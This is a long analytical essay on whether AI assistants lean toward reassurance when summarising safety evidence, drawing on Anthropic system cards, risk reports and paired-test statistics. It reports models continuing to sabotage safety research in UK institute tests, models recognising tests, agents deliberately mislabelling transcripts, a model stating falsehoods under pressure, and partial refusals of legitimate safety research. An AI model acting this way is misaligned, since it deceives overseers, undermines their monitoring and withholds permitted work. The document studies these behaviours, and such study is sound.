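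Anthropic attributes the higher rating to increased uncertainty "in light of recent incident disclosures", which is a weaker claim than that the incidents proved the models more dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The news site concludes that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty and had no new evidence. This separates uncertainty from evidence too sharply, because an incident that surprises a developer is evidence about how well the developer knows its models, even if the behaviour itself was harmless.

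Another change was that the August report covered an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Greater capability could justify a higher rating without any incident, though Anthropic did not give that as its reason. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that goes through the report's argument, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident when it published the report.

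### How doubt can raise a rating

It may seem contradictory for a company to say that its arguments still support "very low" and then to write "low". The two fit together if the rating takes account of the chance that the arguments are wrong. Let *d* be that chance, *r*₁ the risk if the arguments hold and *r*₂ the risk if they don't. The overall risk is

(1 − *d*) *r*₁ + *d* *r*₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r*₁ is 0.1% and *r*₂ is 5%. With *d* at 5%, the overall risk is 0.095% + 0.25%, or about 0.35%. If a surprise raises *d* to 15%, the overall risk more than doubles to 0.085% + 0.75%, or about 0.84%, even though the arguments probably still hold and the risk is probably still 0.1%. A panel that followed the same practice for sea level would raise its overall risk estimate when it lost confidence in an ice-sheet model, even if it had no better model.

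Anthropic gave no such numbers with the ratings in the Opus 5 card's summary or its section on alignment risk, so readers can't tell how far "low" is from "very low". Anthropic said the risk rose when Mythos Preview appeared, but it kept the same label, which shows that one term can cover different levels of risk. The IPCC's terms are also broad, but its readers know the limits of each one.

Such labels are easily confused. The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described the alignment risk as "low", which was more alarming than the "very low" in the body of the document. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. Seven weeks later, the difference between "low" and "very low" was what made news.

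### Whether the ratings lean low

A developer has an interest in a reassuring verdict on its own product, so outside reviews matter more here than they do for the IPCC. METR, with access to unpublished material, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic had also rated this risk, which is separate from misalignment, "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR writes that it does not think the report adequately supports that conclusion.

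This objection is to the argument, and the conclusion could still be right. It does fit the pattern of a label being firmer than the evidence behind it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about another model, similarly argues that in places "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence". The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It gives three grounds for its criticism: the behavioural scores may not measure what they are supposed to, the model may notice that it is being tested, and the AI systems that judge the transcripts are very similar to the model they judge.

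The last point matters because similar models may miss the same faults. Suppose a model fails to recognise a certain fault in 20% of cases, and a judge also misses it in 20%. Both overlook it in 4% of cases if their misses are independent, but in 20% if the judge misses exactly the cases the model misses. A judge similar to the model may therefore add almost nothing, however many transcripts it reads.

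Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raises a similar question of independence. It rates severe misalignment that is present across a model's behaviour, but unknown to the company, as "very unlikely". Four arguments support this rating: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of the alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

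Arguments can add up in this way. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of such misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the other three halves the odds. The odds then fall to 1 to 32, or about 3%. But if the other three all rest on one assumption, such as that hidden misalignment would have left visible traces, it may be right to count them as one argument. In that case the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Only the 3% figure counts as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so judging whether the rating leans low requires examining how much the arguments overlap.

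Reassuring results also come with conditions that are easy to leave out. For the Opus 5 card, the UK institute tested whether models would undermine research on AI safety. In one version, the testers gave a model the record of a task in which it appeared to have already started undermining that research, and let it continue. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1% (95% Wilson interval about 0.04% to 0.5%). The rates for other Claude models were 0.8% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 13.6% for Mythos 5.

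That interval accounts only for sampling error. The institute warned of "substantial limitations". When asked, all the models could reliably tell its tests from real use, so a model might behave well because it had recognised a test. The tests also covered only one kind of sabotage. Anthropic doesn't mention models' ability to recognise tests in the alignment paragraph of its executive summary, but discusses it at length later in the card. Anthropic thinks this ability is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

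An assistant that summarises the system card without its conditions would write "Opus 5 almost never sabotages research". This makes the danger look smaller, whereas dropping the limits from the alarming paper discussed earlier made it look larger. Most of what a system card reports is reassuring, so overstating its findings should usually produce false comfort.

### A model reviews its maker's report

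Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card. The model could read many of the company's internal discussions, including most of those about the assessment, and could send smaller AI agents to check particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and told it not to anchor on earlier reviews of this kind.

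Mythos 5 found the draft honest and often self-critical, and found no claim that misrepresented the internal findings it had checked. It had two main criticisms. The draft omitted how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass the agents' claims on to users without verifying them. The draft also understated measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and revised the text.

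Both objections were that the humans' draft was too mild. If assistants had a strong tendency to play down bad news about AI, we would expect to see it here. The model was assessing a closely related model for the company that made them both, and it could have stopped after the praise. So the case counts against the simplest version of the inheritance argument.

This is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to look for omitted concerns, and a reviewer asked to do that will tend to find some. Nobody planted exaggerations in the draft to see whether Mythos 5 would catch those too. Nobody had a complete list of the omissions either, so its two main findings could be all of them or a small share. Anthropic also asked that the published summary leave out commercially sensitive and potentially dangerous details, which may have kept other criticisms out of it.

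The same card includes a further reason to treat the review with care. Mythos 5 continued to sabotage safety research in 13.6% of the UK institute's samples, and in 15.6% of them its reasoning did not match its output. Those samples began with sabotage already under way, which is very different from an ordinary request to review a document, so the result doesn't show that the review was dishonest. But it makes the review weaker evidence than the same words from a reviewer with no such record. Anthropic describes the exercise as experimental. It included similar reviews in the August Risk Report and in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

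### Reporting faults in data and in their own work

In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to report problems they came across during research. Each model used a small set of existing programs to analyse a dataset. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the programs mishandled the data, for example by recording a broken measurement as zero. Opus 5 pointed out the problem in every case, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 performed at the same level.

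This is good evidence that current models can report inconvenient facts that nobody asked about. But Anthropic itself described the flaws as obvious, and a missing value is not an alarming finding. Every case also contained a problem, so a model that complained about everything would have found them all, although Anthropic also measured false claims. A test for bias about danger would need to check whether a model is as likely to notice a mistake that makes another AI look dangerous as one that makes it look safe. Neither this test nor Mythos 5's review compares alarming and reassuring findings of equal strength.

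Anthropic also measures how candid its models are about their own conduct. In its automated audit, an AI system puts each model through simulated situations in about 3,200 investigations, and a judge scores the results. Opus 5 improved greatly at including important facts and disclosing its own bad or lazy work. It sometimes went too far, confessing to problems in a way Anthropic calls "over-dramatic or distracting".

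The audit also measures self-serving bias, the tendency to favour the model itself or its developer without being asked, and Anthropic found significantly less of it in Opus 5. This is the most worrying bias for an assistant that summarises its developer's safety tests. The objection about similar judges is especially strong here, because the judge is also an AI system. If the judge and the model both treated a flattering account of Anthropic as neutral, the audit would record no bias.

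The search for the July incidents is a real-world example. Anthropic says it examined roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

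The first announcement undercounted the incidents, reporting three when there were at least four. The cause is less clear, but timidity is unlikely, because the search failed to find the transcripts, which is different from reading them and judging the behaviour harmless. A person with a keyword search could have made the same mistake. When a search of this kind overlooks an incident, the count can only be too low. Whatever the cause, a user who receives an incomplete answer is misled.

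A model might also mislabel evidence on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated cases in which AI agents gave transcripts false labels to influence what happened next. The simulations were artificial, and a case study can't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Deliberate mislabeling is a separate cause of error from cautious prose or raters who dislike alarm, and the direction of the error would depend on the outcome the model was trying to bring about.

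The person who writes an assistant's instructions can have a similar influence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. A company might get a comforting summary of a safety test by asking for one, if the model judged that harmless, and a campaign group could get an alarming summary in the same way.

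Finally, an assistant may decline some of the work that would produce an alarming finding. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 5 never fully refused to help with safety research but partially refused in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. Safety research often requires setting up situations in which a model could misbehave, and requests for help with this can resemble misuse. If the assistant refuses the parts most likely to expose a fault, the study will look more reassuring than it should, even if the assistant reports all its results accurately.

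## How to tell bias from proper caution, and how to correct it

Existing studies of assistants leave the question open, mostly because they don't compare alarming and reassuring findings of equal strength. A direct test would give an assistant pairs of research dossiers that differ only in whether the result is alarming. Both dossiers in a pair would give the same figure for how probable the conclusion was before the study. If the assistant still accepted the reassuring conclusions more often, the extra doubt that surprising claims deserve could not justify the difference.

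### Building the pairs

Paired claims used to test for bias should need the same amount of proof, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. One checked case proves that a model sometimes conceals its errors, but no number of clean runs proves that it never does, so an assistant is right to accept the first claim more readily than the second.

One way to arrange this is to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the old and updated versions attempt the same tasks, and in 20 of them exactly one version conceals an error. In the alarming dossier, the updated version conceals the error in 14 of the 20, which is taken to show that the update made concealment more common. In the reassuring dossier, the old version does so in 14 of the 20, which is taken to show that the update made concealment less common. Both dossiers describe the two outcomes as equally probable beforehand, and the counts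 are mirror images, so the evidence is equally strong in each.

Other pairs would cover other subjects, with evidence ranging from weak to strong. The studies must be invented, because the assistant might remember real ones. Each dossier needs a fresh conversation and the same neutral question, since assistants may echo a questioner's worry or hope. The testers must decide beforehand what counts as accepting a conclusion, such as giving it a probability above 70%. Before the test, people who know the field should read the pairs and discard any in which they see a good reason to treat the two dossiers differently.

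### One hundred pairs

Suppose an assistant reads 100 such pairs, with these results:

| | Accepts the alarming result | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the reassuring result** | 40 | 22 |
| **Does not accept it** | 8 | 30 |

It accepted 62 reassuring conclusions and 48 alarming ones. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 70 pairs in which the assistant treated both dossiers alike, because they give no information about which way it leans. That leaves 30 pairs. If the assistant had no lean, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin, so we would expect about 15 to favour the reassuring result, with a standard deviation of √30/2, or 2.7. The actual count of 22 is 2.56 standard deviations too high. Squaring this gives the test statistic, which is easier to calculate directly:

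(22 − 8)² / (22 + 8) = 196/30 ≈ 6.5.

By an approximate calculation, an assistant without a lean would produce a value this large about 1% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.01). An exact calculation based on coin tosses gives 1.6%, which is safer to use with so few pairs.

The size of the bias is much less certain than its existence. The gap in acceptance is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24. The test could also miss a weaker bias. If the unequal pairs had split 17 to 13, the statistic would be only 0.5, and the testers would need about 720 pairs for a 50% chance of detecting a bias of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

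This test can easily produce false positives. Ten rewordings of one pair do not count as ten pairs, and someone testing an unbiased assistant separately on 20 subjects should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied automated searches for patterns in how models behave, and estimated that at least 40% of the patterns reported by the existing methods they tried were false. In their own method, an AI agent must commit to a statistical test before it generates any questions, and must count each pair of matched questions as one observation. Both rules would suit this test.

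### Finding where the bias came from

A split of 22 to 8 would show that the assistant treats equal evidence differently, at least in dossiers like these, but not why it does so. The assistant might have copied the habit from expert prose, or it might have learned it because raters marked down alarming answers.

Running the same pairs on the model before and after preference training would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the unequal pairs split 17 to 13 before that training and 22 to 8 after it. The change from 17 to 22 could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.18 if we treat the two sets as independent), so it would be weak evidence that the raters caused the bias, even though only the later result is statistically significant. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the change would be convincing. An early version of a model may also answer questions poorly, so testers should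 compare the two versions on dossiers that the early one can demonstrably follow. Outsiders can run this comparison only when a developer releases both versions.

The testers could check whether the assistant reacts to tone by writing each dossier twice with identical figures, once in unhedged statements and once in the hedged style of a cautious panel. If the gap in acceptance were 14 points for the hedged dossiers and 2 for the unhedged ones, the assistant would probably be mistaking careful wording for weak evidence. A gap of 14 points in both would suggest that it was reacting to the content. Readers would have to confirm that the rewriting had not changed the strength of the claims, because a word like "may" can convey how strong the evidence is.

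A further comparison tests whether the lean makes the assistant less accurate, using real findings that researchers later confirmed or refuted. Suppose the assistant gives a set of alarming findings an average probability of 40%, and 55% of them turn out to be true. Its signed error is −15 points. If it gives the reassuring findings 60% and 60% are true, its error there is zero, and its doubt about the alarming findings has made it less accurate. But if only 40% of the alarming findings held up, the same doubt was justified. The testers would have to choose the findings without regard to how they turned out, and use only those settled after the model's training data ended.

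### Why counting hedges is not enough

Counting hedges looks like a quicker test. A simple program can do it, and will always give the same text the same score. Madras and colleagues used such a program in one experiment to look for disputed subjects on which GPT-4o-mini sounded too sure. The program gave a reply 1 if it contained no hedging words and 0 otherwise. The researchers assumed that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time on disputed questions, so they searched for subjects where more than 33% of replies had no hedge.

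That was adequate for trying out a search method, but it would be a poor measure of caution about danger, because one "perhaps" in a closing remark makes the whole reply count as hedged, even if it states its main claim flatly. The 67% is also a guess about disputed questions in general, while the right amount of hedging depends on the evidence for each claim.

The score also doesn't show whether a statement understates or overstates the danger. "There is no sign of concealment" and "the model conceals its errors" both contain zero hedges. A summary that gives the count of 6 in 200 with its interval also contains none, although it states its uncertainty in figures. "The model may be hiding most of its errors" counts as hedged, although it greatly exaggerates the danger.

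Hedge counts are more informative within matched pairs. If the evidence is equal and the alarming summaries average three hedges while the reassuring ones average one, the difference needs explaining. But a hedge count would not reveal that an assistant had left out the alarming result entirely. A better measure is to show people only the summary, ask how probable they now think the danger is, and compare their answers with the probability that the dossier supports. This takes more work, but it measures what readers learned from the summary.

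### Separating how likely from how bad

If the tests do find a lean, one remedy is to require separate statements of how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do. A 20% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $200 million have the same expected cost, $200,000, and someone could call either a "low risk". But they need different precautions, perhaps a reserve fund for the first and insurance for the second. A separate probability also makes it easier to notice when an assistant has become vaguer merely because the subject is frightening, as the medical assistants did with severe conditions.

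The drawback of this remedy is that an assistant required to state a severity for every finding will sometimes invent one, because the harm is often harder to estimate than the probability. It should be allowed to say that nobody has estimated the harm.

Assessments could also state likelihoods below the usual scientific standard. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* proposes that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", which matches a standard of proof that courts use and most readers understand. A panel could then report a danger that it considers 55% probable instead of waiting for stronger evidence. It would have to accept that nearly half of such statements will be wrong and that critics will cite those errors.

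### How people read "unlikely"

A correct probability can still mislead if the word for it points the reader away from the danger. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants, the Essex research that Gilliver reported. They compared negative terms that the IPCC recommends, such as "unlikely", with positive ones such as "a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 UK residents read forecasts with one phrase or the other:

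| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability understood | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Picked a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

"Unlikely" did not lower people's estimates of the probability, and if anything raised them slightly. But it made people think of reasons the event would not happen, and it suggested that the claim was extreme and that scientists were divided on it.

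In another experiment, 802 people read one of three versions of an IPCC forecast that warming would reach 3°C. Those told this was "unlikely" guessed that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The wording didn't affect how concerned they were, although in a later experiment with 873 people the positive phrase, "a small probability", did produce more concern. The effect on perceived agreement weakened or vanished when the forecast was higher than people had expected. The researchers have not yet tested policymakers.

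An assistant could avoid much of this by stating the probability as a number. Explaining what range each word stands for helps less. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews studies in which people interpreted the IPCC's terms inconsistently, and only slightly less so when they had the conversion table. People also tended to overestimate low probabilities when they saw only words, so readers can take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than intended and still dismiss the danger. A single figure such as "17%" suggests more precision than most evidence allows, so giving a range such as "10 to 25%" is usually more honest.

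### Giving the tail its own line

The IPCC's 2021 report set a precedent for showing an extreme outcome separately from the main estimate. Stammer (2019) had complained that the warning in the 2013 report was so vague that users could interpret it as they liked. RealClimate (2021) summarises the new report's main projections for 2100 as close to a metre of sea-level rise under high emissions and close to half a metre if countries kept to the Paris agreement. The IPCC drew the extreme outcome as a dashed curve above these projections.

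According to the caption, which the IPCC (2024) also published with the data, the curve shows the 83rd percentile of very-high-emissions projections that include "low-likelihood, high-impact ice-sheet processes that cannot be ruled out". The IPCC leaves the curve out of the likely range, as it does the report's other low-confidence projections. The curve reaches about 1.6 metres by 2100 (1.76 on the graph, which measures from 1900), while the top of the likely range for the same emissions is 1.01 metres (1.17 on the graph). A minister who looks at the figure can see both the expected rise and a much worse one, and can tell that the IPCC has less confidence in the worse projection.

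The curve's value is clearest in long-term planning. Horton and Grandey write that high-end projections are especially useful for planning long-lasting critical infrastructure. They note that the IPCC's report contains two such projections, 1.6 and 2.3 metres. Their own is 1.9 metres, which is the 95th percentile under high emissions.

But nobody can read a probability off the dashed curve. It marks the 83rd percentile, so the chance of a larger rise is 17% only if emissions follow that scenario and the pessimistic treatment of the ice is correct. If someone gave the emissions a 10% chance and the treatment of the ice a 30% chance, the chance of passing the curve in this way would be 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.5%. The label "low likelihood" adds to the confusion because it is a claim about probability, while the IPCC has low confidence in projections of these processes.

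An assistant could follow the same layout with the test that found 6 concealed errors in 200 runs. It would give 3% and the interval in the main line. In a separate line, it would add that if the model had recognised the test, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than the interval suggests, and that the runs can't be used to estimate how much higher. It should include such a line only where the sources describe how the extreme outcome could happen, because people would soon stop reading it if every answer ended with a disaster scenario.

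### Putting disagreement on record

When most of a panel expects a value between 1 and 10 and a few members fear 100, the report can give both ranges and explain why the members disagree. The IPCC does this in places. One figure in its 2021 report compares sea-level projections that treat the ice sheets differently. Some include only the processes in which the IPCC has medium confidence, some include collapsing ice cliffs, and some use specialists' own estimates. Readers can see how much of the range depends on that choice.

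Reporting minority views can create false balance. If 95 of 100 specialists hold one view and five hold another, giving each view equal space misrepresents how opinion is divided. An assistant should therefore say roughly how many specialists hold each view and what evidence the minority relies on. It should also report dissent from alarming conclusions, because including only the dissenters who are more alarmed than the majority would bias the account in the opposite direction.

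### Asking more than once

Panels can collect private estimates before the discussion, and it seems natural to ask an assistant for several estimates too. The benefit depends on how independent they are. If each of *n* estimates has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

*σ* √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

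If the errors in five estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging the estimates reduces it to 4.5 points when the errors are independent, but only to 9.2 when the correlation between them is 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all five share.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shows that asking a model for several estimates in one reply can make its judgments less accurate. In one experiment, four models solved probability problems with known answers. Some problems required them to combine a base rate with new evidence. The average error was 5.1 percentage points when a model gave one estimate, 7.8 when it gave several, and 10.5 when it also had to attach a weight to each. Ignoring the weights on the same estimates left the error almost unchanged, which shows that the request led the models to produce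 worse estimates.

Using several estimates did help with another kind of problem, in which the question gave the same facts as either success rates or failure rates. The error fell from 7.9 points to 2.1 when the estimates were weighted and to 0.1 when they were not. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic did better than either method on both kinds of problem, reducing the error to zero on this kind and 0.8 points on the other. These problems had correct answers that could be calculated, but there is no formula for summarising a disputed literature.

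Jhang stresses that estimates from a single reply depend on each other. Asking for each estimate in a separate conversation avoids this, and using models from different developers is better still, although those models have learned from many of the same texts. This takes several times as much computing.

### Saying beforehand what would change the answer

An assistant or a panel that rejects an alarming claim can state what evidence would make it accept the claim. This guards against weighing each new paper alone against the original doubt and never considering the papers together. If a panel writes that a second independent result would raise its estimate from 9% to 50%, readers can hold it to that when the result arrives.

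The statement can be exact. Suppose a hospital will use the model from the 200 runs only if the upper end of the 95% interval for concealment is below 2.5%. The upper end is now 6.4%. The assistant could say that 800 further runs under the same conditions would meet the requirement if they contained no more than 9 concealed errors, because the combined total of 15 in 1,000 would give an interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, with the upper end just under the limit. Saying this in advance would prevent a developer that hoped for a good result from moving the limit afterwards.

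Such promises can only cover evidence that somebody thought of. Before the Antarctic ozone hole appeared, the chemists would not have listed it among the things that could change their minds. A timid assistant could also demand evidence that nobody can obtain, such as proof of what a model intended, so the conditions themselves need checking.

### Why "be more alarmed" is the wrong instruction

The easiest correction would be to add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to take dangers more seriously. If this tripled the odds it gives to every alarming conclusion, a danger it had put at 10% when the evidence supported 25% would rise to the correct 25%. But a danger it had correctly put at 50% would rise to 75%. And if it had left out the conditions attached to an alarming paper's findings, and so put a danger at 80% when 50% was justified, it would now say 92%. The instruction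 doesn't identify which findings the assistant had underrated, so it would correct some estimates and make others less accurate.

In the paired test, the split might go from 22 and 8 to 8 and 22. The assistant would then be as biased as before in the opposite direction, and McNemar's statistic would still be 6.5 because it squares the difference. If a developer then adjusted the wording until the split was 15 and 15, the statistic would be zero, but the assistant would still give unequal answers to equal evidence in 30 of 100 pairs. A real improvement would reduce the number of unequal pairs, say to 3 and 3, and would also make the assistant's probabilities match how often the findings turn out to be true.

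An instruction to apply the same standard of proof to good and bad news is safer because it doesn't specify a direction. It still needs testing on pairs that the developer didn't use to write it. A correction for timidity could overshoot, as the correction for long answers did in some scoring models.
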